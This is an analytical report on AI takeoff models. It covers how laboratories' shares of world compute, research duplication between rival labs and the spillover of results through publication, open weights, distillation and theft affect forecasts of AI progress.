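Suppose the leading developer's software has been doubling every 4.5 months. One modeller attributes this progress to all the world's research input, and another attributes it to the input of one laboratory with 10.9% of the total. The second modeller needs a larger δ (3.0 times as large at λ = 0.5) because a smaller input has to account for the same progress. When the second modeller projects the laboratory's future progress, the larger δ exactly cancels the smaller input, so the forecast starts at the observed pace. Applying s^(−λ) to that forecast would count the small share twice.

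For a model fitted to one laboratory, only changes in the share matter. If s₀ was the share when the modeller fitted δ and s is the share now, progress runs at (s/s₀)^λ times the speed the model would give with a constant share. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory that doubles its share from 10.9% to 21.8% progresses 41% faster, and one whose share halves progresses 29% slower.

The size of the correction depends on the model. The Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* use world totals, so reading their output as the path of one isolated company requires correcting for the full ratio between world compute and that company's compute. Little correction is needed for the *AI Futures Model*, which follows a single project, or for Chan and colleagues, who start from the recent pace of progress.

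Fitting δ to one laboratory credits that laboratory with what it learned from rivals. The fit also covers a period when the leading laboratories' share of the world's chips was rising. A modeller who extrapolates those laboratories' past compute growth assumes, perhaps without noticing, that their share will keep rising.

### Rising shares and the headroom

OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Epoch's rougher estimates for the other developers show Anthropic's compute growing nearly sixfold during 2025, DeepMind's and Meta's about fourfold, and SpaceXAI's about threefold. The world's stock of compute tripled that year. If the operating stock grew as fast as the number of chips sold, the five developers' combined share of world compute rose from about 27% to 38% that year.

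A leading developer's compute can keep growing faster than the world's only while the developer can take over other people's chips or get new ones that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Epoch AI illustrates how quickly this growth could reach its limit. If the top two developers together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

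In the equations, if each of the two developers went from 10% to 40% of the world's compute, their research would double in speed at λ = 0.5, on top of the effect of the world's growing stock. That is a fairly modest gain for acquiring most of the world's compute. The change would matter much more for the concentration of power, since everyone else's share would fall from 80% to 20%.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the shares are still rising. The industry analyst Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, estimates that the two companies account for about a third of the compute coming online during the year. If the world's operating stock triples in 2026, their combined share of it would rise from 18% to about 28%, slightly above Epoch's illustration. Patel's forecast of a majority by 2028 requires them to keep outbidding everyone else. They have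 the money to try, since their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

Data on compute spending also show the ranking of developers changing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, with Anthropic's spending reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Spending is an imperfect guide to the number of chips because prices differ between contracts and have recently risen. Even so, a model that fixes OpenAI's share at its 2025 value and treats OpenAI as the permanent leader could be out of date within a year or two.

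The headroom runs out sooner if more developers are growing quickly. If all five kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their combined share would rise from 38% to 100% in a little over three years, around early 2029. They can't all keep growing at OpenAI's past rate for longer than that. A forecaster who looks at one company at a time might miss this limit.

Once the leading developers use nearly all the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. In the equations, at λ = 0.5, quadrupling a developer's compute each year doubles its research speed each year, while tripling it multiplies the speed by 1.7. Epoch expects even annual tripling to be hard to sustain. Global spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and fourfold growth at that point would require spending to more than double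 annually. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Even with flat spending, however, the stock of chips would grow for years and the chips would keep improving, so Epoch does not predict an abrupt halt in compute growth.

The same limit applies to Davidson's simplified calculation, in which growth in one project's share of world compute contributes a factor of ten. A developer that starts with 11% can gain at most a factor of nine by taking over all other chips. Any further increase in its largest training run would have to come from compute it uses for experiments or for serving customers.

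### How quickly a share can change

A software-only takeoff might last months, and developers usually need longer than that to increase their share of world compute. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. When demand exceeded its booked capacity in the third quarter of 2026, the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices. Long contracts also tie up much of the capacity that other customers use. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that a lack of money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, which leaves chip supply and existing contracts as the more likely ones.

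A developer can still gain a lot of compute quickly if a rival is willing to sell it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis that SpaceX's own AI developer had used until then, and part of its successor. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 24% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. At λ = 0.5, that much extra compute would speed up Anthropic's research by about 11%.

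Such a deal would be harder to get during a takeoff. SpaceX rented out its chips when that was the best use for them. If chips could instead run AI researchers whose work was accelerating, SpaceX would have a strong reason to keep its own, as would Google and Amazon, which supply most of Anthropic's compute. Developers that rent would therefore be in a weaker position during a takeoff than their shares of compute suggest, although their contracts would protect them for some time.

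### Moving chips from customers to research

A developer can increase its research compute more quickly by serving fewer customers. If OpenAI moved all its customer inference compute to research, starting from its even split between the two in 2025, its research compute would double. That would speed up progress by a factor of 1.4 at λ = 0.5, 1.6 at λ = 2/3 and 2 at λ = 1. Anthropic already uses two-thirds of its compute for research, so the same move would speed up its progress by a factor of about 1.2 at λ = 0.5.

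These gains come only once, because the developer then has no more chips to move from serving customers to research. Doubling research compute this way is equivalent to about seven months of growth in the world's stock of chips.

The technical obstacles to moving chips from serving customers to AI research are probably small. As Albergotti reported, Anthropic already trains models in the evening on some of the Trainium2 chips that serve customers, and pauses the training when demand picks up during the day. Running AI systems as researchers is inference, so chips that serve customers could do it unchanged. Large experiments are more demanding because they need many closely connected chips in one place.

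Money is a more serious limit. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, so the chips it would move are the ones earning the revenue that pays for the others. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion in the coming years, almost all of it on compute.

A short takeoff might still be affordable. About $70 billion of those commitments falls due within 12 months, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. It could probably do without much of its revenue for several months if its lenders and investors stayed calm, but it could not do so for several years. A developer can't know at the start how long its takeoff will last.

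Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and Anthropic has told investors that it has consistently had more demand than compute. A developer that cuts off its customers therefore sends them and their money to rivals that also want to buy chips.

Better software could free chips without the developer turning customers away. If an improvement halves the computation needed to answer a question, the same customers need half as many chips. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through greater efficiency and partly through a lower price. But so far, growing demand has used up the chips such improvements freed.

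Google has more room than the others to increase its AI lab's compute. By Epoch's median estimates, DeepMind used less than half of Google's 3.4 million operating H100-equivalents, and giving it all of them would multiply its compute by 2.2. But about half of Google's AI compute belongs to its cloud business, which has contracts with outside customers. Anthropic is one of those customers, so Google could increase DeepMind's share partly by reducing a competitor's, if it was willing to break the contract or wait for it to expire.

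## Research duplicated across rival laboratories

A developer with 11% of the world's AI compute can do about 11% of the world's AI research, but some of its findings will repeat what its rivals have already found. Takeoff models represent this kind of waste with a single congestion parameter, λ, where a lower value means more waste.

The equation does not specify which researchers make each other less productive when they work in parallel. If this effect occurs only among colleagues in the same organisation, dividing research among rivals can speed it up, but if it occurs across the whole field, dividing research can only slow it down.

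### Crowding within a laboratory and across the field

On the within-organisation reading, λ measures how hard it is to run a large laboratory. More staff need more managers and wait longer for the same chips, and a rival's staff don't lengthen that wait. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the research law this way, with a separate equation for each firm that applies λ to the firm's own inputs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single laboratory and uses an exponent of 1/2 in its main example, so the laboratory needs four times as much research compute to work twice as fast.

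On the field-wide reading, λ measures how quickly a field runs short of separate things to try. Only so many ideas look promising at any one time, and researchers pursue the same ones regardless of where they work. Anyone who estimates λ from a count of all the researchers in a field is using this reading. Davidson does so in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which puts the human research input to AI software at about 20,000 people. He guessed this figure by multiplying DeepMind's staff at the time by 20.

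To compare the two, suppose that N equal laboratories divide a total research input R, so that each has R/N. If crowding happens only inside organisations, each laboratory's own research advances at a rate of (R/N)^λ. (The constant δ and the growing difficulty of the problems are the same for everyone, so they drop out of the comparison.) Each laboratory also gains from its N − 1 rivals. The useful inflow, θ, is the fraction of a rival's progress that is both new to a laboratory and available to it. The rates are then:

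each of N laboratories: (1 + θ(N − 1)) × (R/N)^λ

one merged laboratory: R^λ

With five laboratories and a λ of 0.5, each laboratory progresses 2.2 times more slowly than a merged laboratory would if nothing useful passes between them (θ = 0), and 2.2 times faster if everything does (θ = 1). Each matches the merged laboratory's speed when θ is about 0.31. With a λ of 2/3, each is 2.9 times slower at θ = 0 and 1.7 times faster at θ = 1, and the break-even θ is 0.48.

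The general formula for the break-even value is (N^λ − 1)/(N − 1). The table gives some illustrative values.

| Number of equal laboratories | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2/3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1 |

A low λ favours separate laboratories because a merged one would waste much of its extra staff's effort. If λ is 1, a merged laboratory wastes none of that effort, and rivals can match it only if they share all their results and never duplicate each other's work.

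The 2.2-fold gain from full inflow looks suspicious because it implies that the same people, with the same chips and information, work more than twice as fast when they have five employers instead of one. A merged laboratory could get the same result by organising itself as five divisions that share everything they learn. So the gain measures how much worse one large organisation would be managed than five smaller ones. That disadvantage may be real, but a competent manager could avoid some of it.

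There is no such gain on the field-wide reading. Five laboratories that share everything progress at R^λ, the same rate as the merged one, because the same research effort goes into the same ideas either way. If they share less, they progress more slowly, down to a rate of (R/N)^λ in complete isolation. With a λ of 0.5, dividing the research among five laboratories therefore slows progress by at most a factor of 2.2, and not at all if they share everything.

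### Overlap decides between the readings

Both readings can be expressed in terms of overlap, the fraction of a rival's research that repeats one's own. When laboratories share everything, θ equals 1 minus the overlap.

On the field-wide reading with a λ of 0.5, five laboratories that share everything make 2.2 times as much progress as one would alone. They would make five times as much if none of their work overlapped. The difference implies a θ of 0.31, meaning that 69% of each rival's work is repetition. With a λ of 2/3, the figure is 52%. The field-wide reading therefore implies high overlap, while the within-organisation reading allows it to be low. With a λ of 0.5, five open laboratories make more progress than a merged one that suffers the full congestion penalty if overlap is below 69%, and less if it is above.

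Real laboratories don't share everything, which makes it harder for them to keep up with a single merged laboratory. If only half of what rivals find arrives in time to be useful, five laboratories can keep up only if their overlap is below 38% when λ is 0.5, or below 4% when λ is 2/3.

The formula also adds up the rivals' contributions as though no two of them ever made the same discovery. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) compares discovery to collecting cards from random packets. The collector gets more and more duplicates as the collection fills up, and the number of distinct discoveries likewise levels off as a field uses up what is within reach.

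In an illustrative calculation, five laboratories each find a random fifth of the good ideas currently within reach. Together they find 67% of the ideas, 3.4 times what one finds, which corresponds to a θ of 0.59. Looking only at pairs of laboratories, which overlap by 20%, would suggest a θ of 0.8. If each laboratory instead finds half of the ideas, together they find 97%, less than twice what one finds, and θ falls to 0.23. Overlap therefore rises as each laboratory gets better at searching, unless new ideas come within reach equally fast.

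One version of the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* assumes that progress depends on how many experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its leading model. That number is the firm's research compute divided by the compute used to train its leading model, multiplied by a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are reliable, the factor is 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise the number, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the leading model by the same proportion.

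If five firms merged and kept their leading model the same size, they could run five times as many of these experiments as each ran before. If they instead used the extra compute to make the leading model five times as large, they could run no more experiments than each did before, and so wouldn't learn any more from them.

### Davidson's calibration argument

Davidson argues in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report* that modellers can ignore most of this duplication, because estimates of the returns to research already reflect it. In image recognition, the efficiency of algorithms grew at about 52% a year while research input grew at about 20%, so each doubling of research brought roughly 2.5 doublings of efficiency. Any duplication in those years had already lowered that ratio, so a modeller who made a further deduction for it would be counting it twice.

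Past data determine only the ratio λ/β, so a modeller who lowers λ to allow for more congestion must lower β in the same proportion. The condition for acceleration therefore stays the same.

For the whole economy, for example, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb) estimates a β of 3.1 for 1930 to 2015, assuming that λ is 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that λ is 3/4 and uses a β of 2.4. The returns to research are 0.32 and 0.31 respectively.

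The argument works as long as research input grows at a steady rate. Davidson says that when that growth speeds up, λ matters in its own right, because a lower λ means a longer lag before progress reaches its new pace. In the standard equation, the lag is inversely proportional to λ. Suppose research input and software efficiency have both been tripling each year, and research input then starts to grow tenfold a year. Software efficiency will eventually grow tenfold a year too, but getting halfway there (to 5.5-fold a year) takes about six months if λ is 1 and about twelve months if λ is 0.5.

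The difference is much larger when research input jumps suddenly, and takeoff models include such a jump when AI replaces human researchers. Davidson considers a case where the workforce grows about a thousandfold, so that software efficiency doubles in less than a day instead of two years. He leaves out congestion for simplicity. With congestion at a λ of 0.5, the larger workforce is only 32 times as fast, and the doubling takes about 23 days. Both calculations are consistent with the same historical data.

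The calibration argument therefore works for a forecaster who extends the field's steady growth or only wants to know whether progress will accelerate, but it doesn't cover a change in the amount of duplication. If the laboratories become more secretive and the share of their results that are new falls from 80% to 60%, progress slows by a quarter. In the equation, this lowers δ and leaves the returns to research unchanged. If duplication keeps rising as the field grows, the returns fall as well.

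The argument also doesn't show what would happen if laboratories merged or split. Historical data show how much a field achieved with the number of laboratories it had, and both readings of λ fit those data. The argument doesn't justify applying a field-wide λ to one company's AI workforce either, because the estimate may include crowding between companies.

### How large the penalty might be

Modellers disagree widely about λ. The Full Takeoff Model uses a default of 0.7. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 for the economy as a whole. *GATE* uses 0.4 for software research and 0.14 for chip research, and lets users set the chip value anywhere from 0.0625 to 1.

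The critical review that calls for a larger penalty in Davidson's model relies mainly on Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation on machine learning research. Besiroglu estimated how strongly performance responds to the number of researchers in three subfields, and found elasticities between 0.02 and 0.13. At 0.13, a field with 10 researchers would need about 2,060 more to double its impact. A meta-analysis of research and development more broadly by Sequeira and Neves (2020) found a higher average of about 0.2, which is still far below Davidson's default.

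These numbers are hard to believe as measures of duplication. If λ were 0.13 across the field, five equal laboratories that shared everything would together progress only 23% faster than one alone, and 94% of each rival's work would be repetition. Something else is probably lowering the estimates. Besiroglu counted paper authors, and Davidson points out that authors are not the same as full-time researchers and that many of the new ones are probably young. A field that grows by adding beginners gets less from each additional person, even if no two people work on the same problem. Performance and software efficiency are also different outputs, so an elasticity for one may not apply to the other.

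The review gives further reasons to expect unusual waste in AI. Inexperienced investors put money into hopeless projects, competing companies assign full teams to the same innovation, and the United States and China duplicate each other's work for national security. With a heavier penalty, the most likely date for full automation in Davidson's model moves from 2040 to 2045.

The calibration argument partly answers this, because companies were already competing and investors were already making bad bets in the years that supplied the data. Justifying a larger deduction would require showing that duplication has increased since then. The best candidates for causes of such an increase are growing secrecy and the separation of American and Chinese research. The five-year delay also calls for caution. Lowering λ without changing β reduces the returns to research, so the model no longer matches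 the past and some of the delay comes from the lower returns.

### How often people discover the same thing

A more direct approach is to look for cases of separate groups making the same discovery. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) does this on a large scale. It represents each paper by how later research uses it, and looks for pairs that later research uses in almost the same way. The papers that proposed the Higgs mechanism in particle physics are one example.

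The search found 18,417 papers that might be simultaneous discoveries. The researchers checked 80 of them by hand, all with more than 300 citations, and confirmed 64. Of those, 34 were independent discoveries, in which the papers explicitly refer to their counterparts. In the other 30, the same authors had spread a finding over several publications. So fewer than half of the 80 were cases of independently duplicated research.

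These numbers show that independent discovery is common enough to find dozens of cases, but they don't measure overlap, the fraction of all research that repeats other research. That fraction includes projects that a team dropped when somebody else published first, which leave no second paper to find. But famous results attract more competitors than ordinary ones, so a sample of highly cited papers could make duplication look more common than it is.

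It is also hard to say when two discoveries are the same. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) argues that writers on the subject assume what they set out to explain and lack an agreed frame of reference. In AI research, two laboratories can arrive at the same basic idea and still learn different things from making it work, so a rival's version may be useful even to a laboratory that already has the idea.

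Some duplication has nothing to do with rivalry. *Re-inventing Willis* traces how mathematicians and scientists repeatedly rediscovered the same results. Bienaymé and Cournot worked out the theory of branching processes, which can describe how a family name dies out, in the 1840s. Others rediscovered it at least six times between 1873 and 1944, among them the statistician Ronald Fisher and the physicist William Shockley. The original work was published, so they could have avoided repeating it if they had known to look for it.

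Publication does seem to reduce duplication, though. An American law of 1999 made most patent applications public 18 months after filing, instead of keeping them secret until the patent was granted. In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, Lück, Balsmeier, Seliger and Fleming (2020) measured how often earlier applications blocked later ones, and found that duplication fell after the change. Overlap and spillover are connected, because a laboratory that hears about a rival's result early can stop working on the same thing. Secrecy therefore reduces θ both by holding results back and by letting rivals go on repeating them.

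AI laboratories have also reached the same methods independently. Google Research and DeepMind both developed speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words and a large model checks them all at once, and published it within a few months of each other in 2022 and 2023. DeepMind's paper states that the two groups developed the same core idea independently. Both belonged to Alphabet at the time, so even laboratories with the same owner can duplicate work. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind OpenAI's o1.

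Such cases become known only when both laboratories disclose their work. The known cases can't show whether overlap is nearer 20% or 80%, and the comparison between five laboratories and a merged one changes sign within that range.

### Rivals as insurance

The economist Richard Nelson defended duplicated effort in 1961. He argued that when nobody can tell in advance which approach to a problem will work, paying for several at once can be worthwhile, even though most of the money will be wasted. A laboratory that backs the wrong method may lose a year, but rivals that chose differently keep the whole field from being delayed by the mistake.

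Suppose there are five approaches to a problem, each with an independent 30% chance of success. A single laboratory that puts everything into one approach has a 70% chance of failing. If five laboratories each try a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. If all five choose the same approach, the chance is 30%, the same as for one laboratory. Rivals improve the odds only to the extent that their approaches differ, so the same laboratories can't be both highly duplicative and well diversified.

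A merged laboratory could also fund all five approaches and have the same 83% chance, with fewer people on each. The case for rivals therefore depends on how the merged laboratory's leaders would behave. If they had strong convictions and backed only two approaches, the chance would be 51%. Rival companies have different leaders, so a researcher whose idea is rejected at one can take it to another. But the companies hire from each other and read the same papers, and a visible success at one tends to draw the others toward the same approach.

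The 83% is the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds. Each laboratory's chance stays at 30% unless the winner's method spreads. Having rivals therefore protects every laboratory against choosing the wrong approach if results are shared well, but mostly ensures that one laboratory pulls ahead if they are not. The congestion parameter describes average progress, so it leaves out this difference between winners and losers.

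### Thousands of copies of one researcher

All the estimates of λ are based on human researchers. During takeoff, most researchers would be copies of a few AI models, which could duplicate each other's work more or less than people do.

Copies of the same AI might duplicate more research because they think alike. Suppose a thousand copies each choose an idea at random from a thousand equally good ones. On average they will choose about 632 different ideas. If their shared training leads them all to choose from the same hundred, they will cover a hundred at most, and adding more copies will not raise that limit. A power law such as R^λ has no such limit, so it may overestimate what very large numbers of identical workers can contribute.

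*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an alternative law in which progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 20,000 researchers to 20 million would then make progress only 1.7 times as fast, compared with 32 times under the usual law with a λ of 0.5.

However, a developer can direct copies more closely than it can direct people. It can give each of the thousand a different idea and have every copy read what the others have tried. Copies don't compete for credit or refuse dull assignments. Davidson says AI researchers would coordinate better than humans, think faster and need no sleep, and that every copy could be as good as the best. He guesses that the combined advantage is about 60-fold, but doesn't say how much of it comes from coordination. If the low estimates of λ partly reflect inexperienced recruits, copies would avoid that problem as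 well.

A developer can also reduce congestion by running fewer, faster AI researchers, because a researcher who works through ten ideas in sequence can use the result of each to choose the next. If a laboratory's chips can run either 1,000 researchers at normal speed or 100 at ten times that speed, and λ is 0.5, the 100 faster researchers make 3.2 times as much progress. Experiments that take weeks to run would limit this gain, however quickly the researchers think.

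Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring effective AI labour as C^γ × K, where C is capability, K is the number of AI researchers that the inference compute can run, and γ sets the weight of capability relative to numbers. The standard research law applies the congestion penalty λ to the whole product, which treats making researchers more capable as causing as much congestion as adding more of them. It would make more sense to apply the penalty to K alone. But nobody has a good estimate of γ, and Cunningham and colleagues regard the effect of capability on research effort as the hardest part of their model to measure.

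This kind of coordination happens only within a laboratory. No one assigns different ideas to the AI researchers of rival laboratories, and those researchers will have learned from much the same published science. If each laboratory also has enough AI researchers to explore most of the ideas within reach, the laboratories will tend to make the same discoveries. Automation could therefore reduce duplication within each laboratory while increasing it between them.

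Both changes would favor merged research over divided research. If better coordination raised λ inside a laboratory from 0.5 to 0.9, the useful inflow that five laboratories need to keep up with a merged one would rise from 0.31 to 0.81. Even if every result reached every rival immediately, the five could keep up only if less than a fifth of their work overlapped.

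## How results pass from leaders to followers

Spillover is the fraction of a developer's new results that reaches other developers in time for them to use it. It is 1 in a model that treats all developers as a single aggregate and 0 in a model of an isolated leader. The real value is hard to observe because developers rarely disclose what they learned from each other. It depends partly on whether a follower gets the idea behind a method, the code that implements it, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or only the answers the model gives to users.

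### Publication and staff moves

Every laboratory can read a paper's ideas, and sometimes its code, on the day it appears, so most of the delay comes from how long the developer waits before publishing. Followers can also build a similar system from much less than a full paper. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on an accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the training compute by Epoch's estimate. DeepMind published the missing details on the same day that the academic team published its own paper.

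Results also pass from followers to leaders. Laboratories with little compute, such as DeepSeek, invent methods that the leaders can copy from papers and open models.

Researchers who change employers can share what papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, as soon as they start the new job. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral and from universities into large laboratories, but does not estimate how much knowledge went with them. Higher pay probably draws researchers towards the leaders. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

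### The knowledge that something works

A developer that sells a new kind of AI reveals that such an AI is possible, even if it publishes nothing about the method. Rivals can then concentrate their staff on the approach that worked instead of spreading them over several. Epoch calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others broke soon after the first person did.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its benchmark scores on 20 January 2025, a lag that *How far behind are open models?* puts at 4.3 months. Epoch also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. It is unclear how much DeepSeek owed to o1, since Mark Chen acknowledged that DeepSeek had made independent discoveries.

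On a test of machine-learning programming, open models took more than a year to reach the level of GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Matching GPT-4 probably took longer than copying reasoning because it required an enormous training run, whereas a developer could add reasoning to a model it already had. A follower that knows something works is spared a search, but it still needs the chips. Even if it understood a new method on the day of its release, it might need three months to train a model with it.

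### Open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it, and the developer can't take it back. Followers can get a complete working model this way within hours, though usually not the training data or the failed experiments that preceded it.

Leading developers seldom release the weights of their best models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023, and closed models have always come first in its tests. Open weights therefore mostly give everyone else the results of developers just behind the leaders, often at a low price. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

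The spread of results through open models depends on the choices of a few companies, and these choices change. Baidu abandoned its policy of keeping its models closed after DeepSeek released R1 openly. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original method, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A rival that buys access to a closed model usually gets only the final text, but people now call training on that text distillation too.

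DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's output, and the results show how much behaviour can pass this way. R1 uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token and scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its output scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The training took only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. However, DeepSeek owned R1, and a rival using a leader's model through customer accounts might get less out of it.

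Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The last column of the table is an illustrative calculation that assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a rough figure that Epoch applies to MiniMax.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Implied tokens |
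|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | 130 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tools, coding, computer vision | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers | 1.5 billion |

Followers can start collecting a new model's outputs soon after its release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

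Complaints about Chinese companies distilling American models go back at least to January 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, raised the matter, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. OpenAI has since told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to access American models, Just Security reports. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The earliest campaign they identified was DeepSeek's, which eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* dates to late 2024 or earlier. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab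 of distilling models* (2026).

Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The accusers have an interest in the outcome because they sell competing models, and Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for keeping chip restrictions. None of them has published account records that outsiders could check. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese companies and universities openly describe training on American models' answers (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Large-scale distillation therefore seems well established, even if particular accusations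 are not.

How much the followers gained is much less certain. Anthropic claims that these laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges can't establish that, and DeepSeek's total looks small beside the 4 billion tokens it used with R1, though DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which could help its training without producing much text. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

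Distillation may also give followers better training data, which papers on algorithms do not. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better training data might account for most software progress. If so, a follower that buys a leader's answers gets some of the most valuable input.

### Theft

Stealing the leader's weights would give a follower the model without a training run, although the follower would still need chips to run it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's systems, which gave them access to a model but not a copy of it. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the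 breach within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Such a key lets someone collect a model's answers, so this kind of theft gives a follower no more than distillation does.

### How far followers trail

The best measurements compare open models with closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. AISI used cyberattack tasks, and *How far behind are open models?* used 17 separate benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

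| Test | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| 70 short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model so far and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a generous rule. Requiring the open model to have the higher central score gives the six-month figure. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0)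 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5).

AISI's July 2026 result rests mainly on one open model, GLM-5.2, released in June. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on the short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI puts less weight on the long attacks because it has fewer of them.

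Measurements differ on whether the gap is narrowing. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its count followers have moved closer. But Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has grown since R1.

None of these figures measures spillover directly, because a follower that copied nothing and did all its own research would also have a lag. Open models are also only a rough proxy for followers, since the leading closed developers follow each other too, and much more closely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released models in February 2026 that scored within 1.4 points of each other on Epoch's index, well inside the margin of error.

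### Why equal scores don't mean equal research

For a takeoff model, the follower's test scores matter less than whether its AI can do research as well as the leader's did a few months earlier. One reason to doubt that it can is the difference between scores on public and private benchmarks. When developers can see the questions, or train on similar ones, their models do better on the test than on comparable work elsewhere. Part of the difference might instead arise because evaluators often run open models on private tests through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse.

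Distilled models can also match their teacher on the skills their developers targeted but fall behind on the rest. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse than its larger ones on tasks that require recalling many facts.

Research involves long tasks in which each step depends on the last, and the evidence suggests that the leaders' models are better at such tasks. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A newer open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These results are only suggestive, because breaking into networks isn't AI research.

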